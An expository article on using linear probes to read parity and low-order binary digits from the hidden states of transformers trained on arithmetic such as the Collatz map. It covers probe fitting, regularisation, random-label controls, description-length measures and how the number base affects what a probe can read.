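# Linear probes for parity and low-order residue bits: what they show about a trained network's algorithm

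## Background: hidden states, probes and two meanings of parity

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the internal states of a trained neural network to test whether they can read a property of the input from those states. For networks that do arithmetic, the property is often parity, which is whether the input number is even or odd, or one of the number's next few binary digits. Such probes are often almost perfectly accurate, but high accuracy alone does not show that the network has learned part of an arithmetic algorithm, for instance that it works out whether a number is odd and then uses the answer. That conclusion depends on several further assumptions.

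### How a network holds a number

Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained small transformers on one step of the Collatz map, which sends an even number n to n/2 and an odd number n to 3n + 1. Transformers are the architecture behind current language models. A transformer's input is a sequence of units called tokens, and in these experiments each token is one digit of n in a chosen base. In base 8, 173 is written as 255, so the input has three digit tokens. Since 173 is odd, the correct output is 3 × 173 + 1 = 520, which is 1010 in base 8.

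The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of 256 numbers in the main model, which also carries information about the token's position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update at layer l as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

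h′ = h(l−1) + Attention(h(l−1))

h(l) = h′ + MLP(h′)

A layer adds to the vectors it receives rather than replacing them. This is one reason a property of the input can remain readable many layers later, even if no layer has used it.

A *hidden state* is the vector a network computes at one layer and one position while processing an input. Gomezjurado Gonzalez's main model has a six-layer encoder, which processes the input digits, and a six-layer decoder, which writes the output digits using the encoder's final states. The encoder therefore produces eighteen hidden states for the three digits of 173, not counting the starting vectors.

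A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine what its layers do. In a *frozen* network the weights stay fixed, so researchers can run a few thousand integers through it, collect the hidden states, and treat them as an ordinary dataset with one row per integer.

### Linear probes

The word "probe" in this sense comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), in which Alain and Bengio studied networks that classify images. They fitted a classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b) to the hidden states h at one layer. The matrix W and the vector b are the numbers adjusted during fitting, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, one per class. With only two classes, as for parity, the probe needs just one weighted sum and predicts "odd" when w·h + b is above zero. For a hidden state of 256 numbers, that is 257 numbers to fit. Alain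 and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers, because taking the measurement leaves the network unchanged. A target is *linearly decodable* when a linear probe predicts it well above chance on inputs not used to fit the probe.

Probing is slightly older than its name. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) traces the practice to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

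The parity of n follows from its digits, so the input already contains all the information needed to determine it. Alain and Bengio explain what later layers can do with such information using the data processing inequality. If X produces Y and Y produces Z, Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. Later layers can therefore keep, lose or rearrange information about the input, but they cannot add to it. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of raw file data. The printout holds more information, but only the picture would let a person spot the lion in time. Probe accuracy similarly measures how easy the target is to recover with one weighted sum, not whether the earlier layers computed it. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the target may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

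### Residues and low-order bits

The *residue* of n modulo m, written n mod m, is the remainder after dividing n by m. A *low-order residue bit* is one of the last few binary digits of n. The k-th bit from the right is floor(n / 2^(k−1)) mod 2, where floor rounds down to a whole number. For example, 173 is 10101101 in binary, and its four lowest bits, from the right, are 1, 0, 1, 1.

| k | k-th bit of 173 from the right | 173 mod 2^k |
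|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 13 |

The lowest k bits together carry the same information as the residue modulo 2^k. For example, the residue 13 modulo 16 gives the lowest four bits, since 13 = 1 + 0·2 + 1·4 + 1·8. But a probe for n mod 16 has to choose among sixteen classes, while a probe for the fourth bit chooses between two. Guessing is right about one time in sixteen for the residue and about half the time for the bit.

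These bits are worth looking for in a network that does arithmetic. In the one-step Collatz map, for example, the lowest bit determines which of the two rules applies. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained transformers on a harder version, jumping from an odd number to a distant successor in its Collatz sequence. The models learned the task one class of inputs at a time, where the numbers in each class shared a residue modulo a power of two. They were almost perfectly accurate on the classes they had learned and right less than 1% of the time on all other inputs. This pattern fits the mathematics, because the binary form of the input determines how many times the calculation has to loop. It is fairly strong evidence that low-order bits matter to what those models do, and it comes entirely from their outputs, not from probes.

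### Integer parity and bit-string parity

Two different functions are called "parity", and results about one do not carry over to the other. *Integer parity* is n mod 2, which is 0 if the integer n is even and 1 if it is odd. *Bit-string parity* is 1 if a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The integers 172 to 175, written in binary, cover all four combinations of the two parities.

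| n | Binary | Integer parity | Number of ones | Bit-string parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 172 | 10101100 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 173 | 10101101 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 174 | 10101110 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 175 | 10101111 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Changing the second bit from the right turns 173 into 175. The integer is still odd, but the parity of the string has flipped. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) uses a measure of this behaviour called *average sensitivity*, which is the number of positions at which flipping the bit changes a function's result, averaged over all bit strings of a given length. Bit-string parity has average sensitivity L on strings of length L, the largest possible, because every flip changes the answer. The average sensitivity of integer parity is 1 at any length, because only the last bit counts.

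The gap affects what a network can compute. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that the average sensitivity of any function a one-layer transformer computes grows at most roughly as the square root of L, so no such transformer can compute bit-string parity for all lengths. Two layers can suffice, but the known two-layer constructions rely on features that practical transformers lack. Kozachinskiy and colleagues needed four layers to avoid those features. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gives a bound for idealised transformers in which each attention head attends to a single position. If such a model computes parity by writing out intermediate steps, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the length of the string.

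Integer parity doesn't have this difficulty when the base is even, because the last digit determines it. For example, 173 ends in 5 in base 8, and 5 is odd. In an odd base, parity depends on all the digits. In base 3, 173 is 20102, and its parity is that of the sum of its digits, which makes the task much more like bit-string parity. Even for two bits, bit-string parity is XOR, which no linear classifier can compute from the raw bits. A paper that reports a probe for "parity" may therefore describe a trivial task or quite a demanding one, depending on which function the term refers to and how the input is written.

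### Why researchers use arithmetic

Claims about the algorithm inside a network are hard to check on ordinary language because nobody can write down the correct procedure. In arithmetic, by contrast, the experimenter knows the right answer to every input, as Gomezjurado Gonzalez points out, as well as procedures that produce it and the intermediate values each procedure would need.

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) made early use of this in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. They trained a recurrent network, which takes in one symbol at a time, to evaluate bracketed sums, and wrote down two ways to do it. A *recursive* strategy finishes the innermost bracket first and stores the outer results for later. A *cumulative* strategy keeps a running total of the whole expression and tracks whether to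 add or subtract the next number. Just after the 3 in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the recursive strategy holds −1, the value of the current bracket, while the cumulative strategy holds 6, the value of everything so far.

Hupkes and colleagues fitted linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict each strategy's sequence of values from the hidden states. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions for the cumulative strategy correlated with the true values at 0.95, against 0.52 for the recursive one. Comparing the two correlations helps show which strategy the network uses, which a test of the output could not do because both strategies end in the same correct answer. Because the cumulative strategy was written out as a procedure, the researchers could also see where the network departed from it. The probes did poorly on expressions whose brackets nest to the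 right, although the strategy does not need to store earlier signs for these, so the researchers concluded that the network only roughly approximated it.

### From "readable" to "used": five steps

Hupkes and colleagues wrote that if a probe predicts the values accurately, "this indicates that the hypothesised information is indeed computed by the network". In a survey of the field nine years later, Barez and colleagues accept a successful probe as evidence that the hidden states encode a property, but not as evidence that the network uses it. Breaking the argument from a parity probe to a parity algorithm into five steps, each of which needs its own evidence, makes it easier to judge how far these positions differ.

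1. **A linear probe reads the target on new inputs.** Accuracy on the examples used to fit the probe would not establish this, because a probe with enough adjustable numbers can memorise them.

2. **The target was not already readable from the input or from an untrained network.** This does not follow from step 1, because a probe can succeed on structure that was there before training. Alain and Bengio saw this in a network for handwritten digits: before any training, its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that low-order residues of n were as readable from a randomly initialised encoder as from a trained one.

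3. **The probe could not have read arbitrary labels equally well.** This does not follow from step 2, because training may only have spread the inputs further apart in the space of hidden states, which would make almost any labelling easier to fit. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed to check this with tasks whose labels are random, so that any success on them belongs to the probe.

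4. **The network's output depends on the target.** This does not follow from step 3, because researchers fit the probe separately, after training, and nothing in that procedure involves the output. Evidence has to come from interventions such as *erasure*, which removes directions from the hidden states until no linear probe can read the property, and *patching*, which replaces part of the internal state with the state from another input to see whether the output follows.

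5. **The output depends on the target in the way the proposed algorithm says.** This does not follow from step 4, because different algorithms can depend on the same property. A Collatz network might use parity to choose between halving and 3n + 1. It might also have learned a separate habit for each possible last digit, in which case disturbing parity would damage the output just as much although the network contains no general odd-or-even test.

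Published results often support some of these steps and leave others open. On a sequence task named Parity, *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports probe accuracies between 0.9997 and 1.000, while probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is about as clear as evidence for step 3 gets, but it does not address step 4. Interventions can also be hard to interpret. Belinkov describes experiments by Elazar and colleagues (2021) in which removing a highly readable property from a language model did not necessarily harm its predictions much. This may mean that the model made little use of the property, but Barez and colleagues caution that a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network could have kept the output intact.

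The steps give an order for gathering evidence, but a network can satisfy a later step without satisfying an earlier one. For example, its output may well depend on parity that it stores in a form no weighted sum can extract, so a failed linear probe does not rule out a parity algorithm.

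## How a parity probe is fitted, and how its settings change the result

To claim that a network has learned a parity algorithm, researchers first need to show that a linear probe can read the parity of new integers from the network's hidden states. The result depends on how they choose the target, scale the hidden states, penalise the probe and split the data. Some of these choices can reduce the probe's accuracy from near-perfect to chance without any change to the network.

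### The procedure

The first version of Gomezjurado Gonzalez's Collatz paper, from March 2026, describes a fairly standard procedure. For the network that reads integers up to 10,000 as base-8 digits, the steps are:

1. Take 5,000 integers that the network did not see in training and run them through the frozen encoder.
2. Average the final-layer hidden states over all positions, so that every integer gives one vector z of 256 numbers, however many digits it has.
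3. Standardise each of the 256 coordinates, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Fit a logistic regression with an L2 penalty to 80% of the integers, or 4,000.
5. Count how often the probe is right on the remaining 1,000.

Logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability that the integer is odd, p = σ(w·z + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Let a_i be the correct answer for the i-th integer, 1 for odd and 0 for even. Fitting means searching for the w and b that minimise

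L(w, b) = −(1/N) Σ [a_i log p_i + (1 − a_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ(w_1² + … + w_256²)

with N = 4,000. The first term is large when the probe gives the correct answer a low probability. The second is the L2 penalty, which makes large weights expensive, and λ sets how expensive. The paper does not state the value of λ. It lists scikit-learn among its software, and that library's logistic regression applies a mild L2 penalty by default, so this is a reasonable guess at what the probe used.

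The paper reports 99.7% accuracy for parity early in training, or three errors on 1,000 test integers. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 99.1% to 99.9%, so sampling error from the choice of test integers hardly matters here. It matters more for weak probes, because the standard error near 50% accuracy is 1.6 percentage points.

### Choosing the target

Gomezjurado Gonzalez fits a separate yes-or-no probe for each of the four lowest bits, with targets floor(n / 2^(k−1)) mod 2 for k = 1 to 4. The paper describes the probes above parity as equivalent to testing whether n mod 2^k is readable once the coarser residue is known. If a single linear probe can read a bit for all integers, the bit is also readable once the coarser residue is known, but the converse can fail. For example, a network might store the lowest bit in one coordinate and, in another, whether the two lowest bits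 differ. The other coordinate then equals the second bit for even numbers and its opposite for odd numbers. Anyone who knows the parity can therefore read off the second bit, but a single linear probe for all integers fails because it would have to compute XOR.

A researcher could instead fit one probe that chooses among all sixteen residues modulo 16, or place the residues on a circle. On the circle, the residue r modulo m becomes the point (cos(2πr/m), sin(2πr/m)). A linear regression predicts the two coordinates, and the probe's answer is the residue whose point is nearest to the prediction. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, used circular targets to probe language models for residues modulo 2, 5, 10 and 100.

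These formats can give opposite results on the same network. For example, if a network stores the residues 0, 1, 2 and 3 modulo 4 as the four compass points of a circle, a circular probe reads them perfectly. A four-class probe does too, because each point lies furthest out in its own direction. But a parity probe fails, because 0 and 2 are on opposite sides of the circle, as are 1 and 3, and no straight boundary separates one pair from the other. Logistic regression ends up with weights near zero and chance accuracy. If the network instead stores the two bits in separate coordinates, the parity and four-class probes both succeed, while the circular probe can't distinguish 0 from 1 or 2 from 3 and is right about half the time.

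Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to three digits and varied whether a number was a single token or one token per digit. They fitted several kinds of probe to the same hidden states to predict each digit of the sum. In networks that read and wrote whole numbers as single tokens, an ordinary ten-class linear probe recovered all three digits from the last layer, but a circular probe did not. They concluded that these networks store the digits in some form other than a circle.

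The choice of target also seems to affect the results of Barman and colleagues. They fine-tuned the small language model Llama-3.2-1B on addition, with extra training that encouraged its hidden states to represent number structure. Their probes recovered the sum modulo 2 in 100% of cases and modulo 5 in 95.8%. Together these residues determine the last digit, so combining the two probes would give the correct last digit about 95.8% of the time. The circular probe fitted directly to the sum modulo 10 reached only 84.8%. All three probes read the same hidden states, so the 11-point gap comes from the format of the target rather than from what the model represents.

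### How much a probe can fit by itself

A linear probe with enough weights can fit any labels, including random ones. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many points this takes. Take N points with no accidental alignments among them and a linear classifier with P adjustable numbers. Of the 2^N ways to label the points with two classes, the number that the classifier can separate perfectly is

C(N, P) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose P−1)]

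When N is no larger than P, the classifier can separate every possible labelling. When N = 2P, the terms in brackets add up to half the total of a row of Pascal's triangle, so the classifier can separate exactly half of all labellings. As a rule of thumb, a linear probe in d dimensions can fit about half of all labellings of 2d points. With 256 coordinates plus the constant b, P is 257, so the probe can fit half of all labellings of 514 integers.

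| Integers with random labels | Chance that a linear probe fits them all |
|---|---|
| 257 or fewer | 100% |
| 450 | 99.9% |
| 514 | 50% |
| 560 | about 3% |
| 600 | about 0.02% |

A perfect fit to 450 integers would therefore not be evidence that the hidden states contain parity. With 4,000 integers, a perfect fit to random labels is practically impossible, but accuracy on the fitting data is still inflated. If the labels were random, a least-squares probe with 257 adjustable numbers would get roughly 60% of the 4,000 labels it was fitted to right, and 50% on new integers. The probe should be judged only by its accuracy on the 1,000 held-out integers.

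Cover's result lets the weights be any size. In practice, hidden states often vary mostly along a few directions, and a probe penalised for large weights can make little use of the others. In Gomezjurado Gonzalez's base-2 network, a measure of how many directions share most of the variance was 5.2, out of 256, shortly before the network collapsed. A penalised probe on such states would fit far fewer random labellings than Cover's formula allows. It might also miss parity if the network stored it in a direction with little variance.

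A nonlinear probe, usually an MLP with one hidden layer, can fit more. It can find properties that the network stores in a curved or tangled form, but it can also compute the property itself. XOR needs only two hidden units:

x1 XOR x2 = max(0, x1 + x2) − 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

With more units, the same construction gives a zigzag function that separates odd sums from even ones. Integers up to 10,000 have at most nine digits in base 3, and the digits add up to at most 17, so 17 hidden units are enough to compute parity from the digit sum. The MLP probes of Baeumel and colleagues had 64 hidden units. A probe of that size could in principle compute parity from states that hold only the base-3 digits, so its success would show little about what the network had computed. Whether fitting would find this solution depends on the data and the training settings.

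Baeumel and colleagues used linear probes with 2,570 parameters and MLP probes with 17,098. In networks that read whole numbers but wrote single digits, starting with the units, the MLP probes predicted the tens and hundreds digits of the sum better than chance in the second and third of four layers, but not in the last. The linear probes did not predict them better than chance in those middle layers. Baeumel and colleagues suspected that the MLP probes succeeded because of their greater capacity. This is plausible, since the middle layers probably still hold the two numbers to be added, and a nonlinear probe could do some of the adding. Fitting the same probe to an untrained network would be a good check.

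### The penalty and the scale of the coordinates

The L2 penalty grows with the square of each weight, and the weight a feature needs depends on the units of its coordinate. Suppose a probe needs a weight of 2 on a coordinate with standard deviation 1. If the same feature were in a coordinate with standard deviation 0.01, the probe would need a weight of 200, and the penalty would rise from 4λ to 40,000λ, where λ is the penalty strength. Standardising the coordinates removes this difference.

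To see how much this can matter, suppose one coordinate is +0.01 for every odd number and −0.01 for every even one, while the other 255 are unrelated to parity and have standard deviation 1. The result is easiest to calculate for ridge regression, which fits targets of +1 and −1 by minimising the summed squared error plus α times the sum of squared weights. A probe fitted on 4,000 integers has roughly the following accuracy on new ones.

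| Penalty α | Raw coordinates | Standardised coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 92% | 100% |
| 4 | 64% | 100% |
| 40 | 51% | 100% |

The parity coordinate is equally informative in every row, but under a strong penalty the probe gives it only a small weight. Accidental correlations with the other 255 coordinates, which add very little to the penalty, then outweigh its contribution. Someone who saw only the 51% result would probably conclude that the network does not represent parity.

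Standardisation does not always solve the problem, because a low-variance direction can combine several high-variance coordinates. Suppose one coordinate holds s + 0.01a and another holds s − 0.01a, where a is +1 or −1 depending on parity and s is an unrelated quantity with standard deviation 1. Both coordinates already have a standard deviation of about 1, so standardising changes almost nothing, and the probe still needs weights of 50 and −50 to recover a. Rotating the states to make their coordinates uncorrelated and then rescaling them would help here, but it also amplifies directions that contain only noise. Standardisation also means that the fitted weights apply to the rescaled coordinates, so researchers need to convert them back before removing a parity direction from the network.

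Too weak a penalty makes the fit unreliable when there are about as many examples as dimensions. If a linear probe can separate the fitting data perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty has no best solution, because doubling all the weights of a separating probe always lowers the loss. For least squares with P adjustable numbers and N integers, accidental correlations add an error on new data of about P/(N − P − 1) times the variance that the hidden states cannot explain. With 257 adjustable numbers and 4,000 integers, this factor is about 0.07. With 300 integers it is about 6, which would hide most weak signals.

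The usual way to choose λ is to set aside part of the fitting data, say 800 of the 4,000 integers, try a range of values and keep the one that does best on those 800. The 1,000 test integers should not be used to make this choice. Someone who tried twenty independent settings on a network with no readable parity and reported the best test accuracy would on average get about 53% instead of 50%. Picking the best layer or training checkpoint by test accuracy inflates the result in the same way.

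### Which kinds of regularisation help

Penalties, rank limits and early stopping all restrict what a probe can fit, but they do not all prevent it from learning arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang compared several methods in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for the part of speech of each word, then fitted the same probes to random labels that were fixed for each word type. A useful setting would keep accuracy high on the real task and lower it on the random one.

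| Setting | Linear probe: real / random | MLP, one hidden layer: real / random |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 97.2 / 71.2 | 97.3 / 92.8 |
| Dropout of 0.4 | 97.1 / 67.3 | 97.5 / 93.4 |
| Rank or hidden layer limited to 10 | 97.0 / 64.0 | 97.2 / 80.6 |

Dropout, which switches off random inputs or hidden units during fitting, was then the most popular way to restrict probes. It helped the linear probe a little but made the MLP slightly better at fitting random labels. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better and barely hurt performance on the real task. Early stopping did not help at any of the limits Hewitt and Liang tried, from 50,000 gradient steps down to 1,500.

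Weight decay, another name for the L2 penalty, worked at some values and not at others. On a harder task, predicting which other word each word depends on, a decay of 0.1 lowered the MLP's accuracy from 93.0% to 84.3% on random labels and from 92.3% to 90.5% on the real task. Using fewer training sentences worked well for parts of speech but considerably worsened results on the dependency task. Hewitt and Liang also point out that the usual goal of regularisation, closing the gap between training and test accuracy, is not enough to stop a probe from memorising.

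A yes-or-no linear probe for parity has a single row of weights, so its rank is already 1 and a rank limit changes nothing. The main settings left to vary are the penalty and the number of integers used to fit the probe. A rank limit would affect a sixteen-class residue probe, but at rank 2 that probe could still read residues arranged on a circle.

### Positions, splits and scores

Averaging over positions is convenient, but it restricts what the probe can do. For an integer with m positions,

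w·z + b = (1/m) Σ (w·h_j + b)

where h_j is the hidden state at position j. The probe computes the same weighted sum at every position and averages the results. It cannot single out the last digit unless the hidden states themselves carry information about position. If they held only the identity of each digit, the base-8 numerals 12 and 21 would have the same average, although they stand for 10 and 17. Averaging also dilutes a feature that appears at one position only. In base 8 about 95% of the integers up to 10,000 have four or five digits, so parity stored only at the last digit would shrink to a quarter or a fifth of its size. In base 2 there can be 14 digits.

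The alternative to averaging over positions is to probe one position at a time. Baeumel and colleagues used the equals sign, because by then the network must have assembled whatever it needs to write the first output token. Barman and colleagues collected states at the last token of each number and at the point where the answer begins. In models like these, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the state at the first digit of a long number cannot contain the last digit, which determines parity in base 10. A parity probe at the first digit would therefore fail however well the model had learned arithmetic. In an encoder, attention runs in both directions, so if a probe can read parity at the first digit, the network has moved the information there. Averaging over positions would hide this.

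The data should be split by integer, so that no integer appears in both the fitting and test sets. A random split does this in the Collatz protocol, where each integer appears once, but not when the inputs are pairs. Barman and colleagues drew 12,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 and used 75% of them for fitting. Each value of the first number appeared in about nine fitting pairs, so almost every value in the test set also appeared in the fitting set. The hidden states of Llama-3.2-1B have 2,048 coordinates, more than the 1,000 possible values, so by Cover's result a linear probe could in principle learn the last digit of each value separately. They report 99.6% accuracy for the first number's last digit after the extra numerical training. This may well reflect a general last-digit feature, but this split cannot rule out memorisation. The probes for the sum are somewhat reassuring. Sums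 also repeat across the split, yet in a model with ordinary fine-tuning the probe for the sum's last digit reached only 12.7% accuracy, so it had not simply memorised the last digit of each sum.

Accuracy also needs comparing with chance, which depends on the number of classes. Cohen's kappa does this with one formula:

κ = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Guessing gives 0 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table applies it to the probes that Barman and colleagues fitted for the sum.

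| Residue of the sum | Chance | Ordinary fine-tuning | κ | Extra numerical training | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mod 2 | 50% | 62.5% | 0.25 | 100.0% | 1.00 |
| mod 5 | 20% | 25.4% | 0.07 | 95.8% | 0.95 |
| mod 10 | 10% | 12.7% | 0.03 | 84.8% | 0.83 |
| mod 100 | 1% | 1.4% | 0.00 | 9.6% | 0.09 |

The exact target also affects kappa. Gomezjurado Gonzalez's probe for the fourth bit started at an accuracy of 0.676, which is a kappa of 0.35. The same accuracy from a sixteen-class probe for n mod 16 would be a kappa of 0.65. Chance accuracy can also be far from one over the number of classes. Only 18% of the integers up to 10,000 have a 1 as their fourteenth bit, so a probe that always answers 0 is right 82% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

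Random seeds also affect the result. Penalised logistic regression has a single best solution, so the probe's own starting point does not matter, but the random split of the data does, and the network's training seed usually matters far more. A confidence interval from 1,000 test integers applies to one trained network, not to the training method. In one of Gomezjurado Gonzalez's other experiments, two runs that differed only in the seed for the training data ended at 54.4% and 93.6% output accuracy, each with an interval of less than 1.5 points on either side. Baeumel and colleagues probed five checkpoints per condition, but they chose those with the highest task accuracy, so their error bars describe successful networks rather than typical ones.

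### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Two probes can be equally accurate even if one needed a handful of examples and the other needed thousands. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that distinguishes them. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, an efficient code needs −log2 p bits for each label, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer. But Bob does not have Alice's fitted probe, so the total must also include the bits it takes to get the probe to him.

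Their *online code* avoids sending the probe directly. Alice sends a small first block of labels without any compression. Both of them fit the same probe to that block and use it to encode the next one, then refit on everything sent so far, and so on:

L = t_1·log2 K − Σ log2 p_i(block i+1)

Here t_1 is the size of the first block, K is the number of classes, and p_i is the probability that the i-th probe gives to the correct labels of the next block. For the parity of 4,000 integers, sending every label uncompressed takes 4,000 bits. Suppose a probe gives each parity a probability of 50% until it has been trained on 64 integers, and then gives the correct parity a probability of 99%. The total is about 120 bits. If the probe needs 2,000 training integers instead, the total is about 2,030 bits, even though the final accuracy is the same. Random labels would take at least about 4,000 bits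 on average.

Voita and Titov also used a *variational code*, which explicitly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. The probe is a probability distribution over weights, and weights that need little precision take few bits. The total code length is the KL divergence of this distribution from one agreed in advance, plus the expected number of bits needed to send the labels. The variational code shows how large a probe the task requires, while the online code is easier to add to an existing experiment. The two codes gave closely matching results when Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a two-hidden-layer MLP.

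| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real / random labels | Online code in kilobits: real / random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the description length was shorter for the real labels, which suggests that the states represent the real labels better. Description length also stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy did not, so researchers who use it have less need to search for the right probe size.

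### Should probes be simple?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued against restricting probes at all. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a target T and a hidden state R, which is how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. Any probe gives a lower bound on it:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the target before seeing the state, and H_q is the probe's average loss in bits on new examples. For parity, H(T) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.02 bits shows that the states carry at least 0.98 bits of information about parity. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this definition researchers should always use the best available probe, however complex it is. Hewitt and Liang asked whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned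 the task, and Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy.

Pimentel and colleagues also show that, under this definition, hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves, provided that different sentences always produce different states. Likewise, if no two integers share a hidden state, the states contain exactly 1 bit about parity, and this is true of almost any network, trained or not. Pimentel and colleagues say that this casts doubt on probing, and that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. In the meantime, they suggest measuring how much information the states add over a simpler version of them, such as an embedding of the word without its context. By this measure, BERT, a widely used language model, added information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages.

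In *Pareto Probing* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues accept that optimising a probe only for accuracy reveals something about the sentence but nothing about the representation. They propose reporting the trade-off between accuracy and complexity across a range of probes. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), Zhu and Rudzicz defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction between what the states contain and what the probe learns. They also show that random-label controls and comparisons with simplified states make essentially the same errors and mostly agree in practice.

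The case for simple probes seems stronger for parity, because the hidden states almost always contain the information and the open question is how accessible it is. Linear access is one sensible standard, since the next layer starts by taking weighted sums of the hidden state and can pick up a linear feature in one step. There is some evidence that how easily a property can be extracted is related to whether the model uses it. Belinkov cites a 2021 study of language tasks by Lovering and colleagues, which found that models' predictions were more consistent with properties that had shorter description lengths, though this is a correlation.

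A parity experiment could follow the *Pareto Probing* proposal by starting with a linear probe and adding hidden units a few at a time. If the states represent parity along its own direction, accuracy should start high and barely change. If they contain only base-3 digits, accuracy should start near 50% and rise as the probe becomes large enough to compute parity from the digits.

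## When parity can be read directly from the input digits

If the input digits already show whether a number is odd, a probe can read parity from a network that has learned nothing. How much the digits show depends on the base. When 173 is written in base 8, each of its four lowest bits can be read from a single digit. In base 10, only the lowest bit can, and in base 3, each of the four bits depends on every digit.

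### The same number in three bases

If the base-b digits of n are d0, d1, d2 and so on, from right to left, then n = d0 + b·d1 + b²·d2 + …. A rule for a low-order bit needs only the terms that can affect that bit.

In **base 8**, 173 is written 255. Every term after d0 is a multiple of 8, so n mod 8 = d0, and the last digit gives the three lowest bits. Here that digit is 5, so the bits are 101. Dividing n by 8 and rounding down leaves d1 + 8·d2 + …, which is odd exactly when d1 is odd. The fourth-lowest bit is therefore the parity of the second-to-last digit, which is also 5, so the bit is 1.

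**Base 10.** The terms 10·d1, 100·d2 and so on are all even, so the parity of n is the parity of d0. The second bit is the parity of floor(n/2), which equals floor(d0/2) + 5·d1 + 50·d2 + …. Since 5·d1 is odd exactly when d1 is, and the later terms are even,

second bit = (floor(d0/2) + d1) mod 2

For 173 this is (1 + 7) mod 2 = 0. The rule is an XOR of two bits, one computed from the last digit and one from the tens digit. It also follows from a formula that Gomezjurado Gonzalez derives for the digits of n/2 in even bases. Each higher bit depends on one more digit. For example, the third bit is the parity of the hundreds digit XORed with a function of the last two digits.

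**Base 3.** 173 is written 20102. Every power of 3 is odd, so n has the same parity as the sum of its digits. Only the 1s affect that parity, so n is odd exactly when it has an odd number of 1s. Replacing each digit with its own parity turns 20102 into 00100, which reduces the problem to bit-string parity. The second-lowest bit of n also depends on all the digits. Since 3 is one less than 4, n mod 4 is the alternating sum of the digits from the right, taken modulo 4. For 173 this is 2 − 0 + 1 − 0 + 2 = 5, or 1 modulo 4.

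| Bit, from the right | Base 8 | Base 10 | Base 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (parity) | last digit | last digit | all digits |
| 2 | last digit | last two digits | all digits |
| 3 | last digit | last three digits | all digits |
| 4 | second-to-last digit | last four digits | all digits |

Other even bases follow the same pattern. If the base is 2^a times an odd number c, the last digit gives the number's lowest a bits, which is one bit in bases 6 and 10, two in base 12 and three in base 24. If c is 1, the base is a power of two and every higher bit also comes from a single digit. Otherwise, the next bit is an XOR across two digits.

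Charton and Narayanan's results on the longer Collatz task roughly follow this pattern. They trained one model for each base from 2 to 57. All fourteen bases divisible by 4 reached at least 95% accuracy, but only five of the other fourteen even bases did, and no odd base got above 89%. According to them, models learn faster in even bases because binary endings are easier to learn there. The base also changes how carries spread when a model multiplies by 3, so access to the low-order bits is probably only part of the explanation.

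### One-hot digits and digits as numbers

Whether a linear probe can apply these rules depends on how the input represents each digit. A *one-hot* format represents a base-8 digit as eight coordinates, one per symbol, with a 1 for the symbol present and 0 elsewhere. The probe's score is then the weight of that symbol plus a constant. A probe can read parity perfectly by giving 1, 3, 5 and 7 a weight of +1 and the other symbols −1. With other weights, it can read any of the 256 yes-or-no properties of a base-8 digit.

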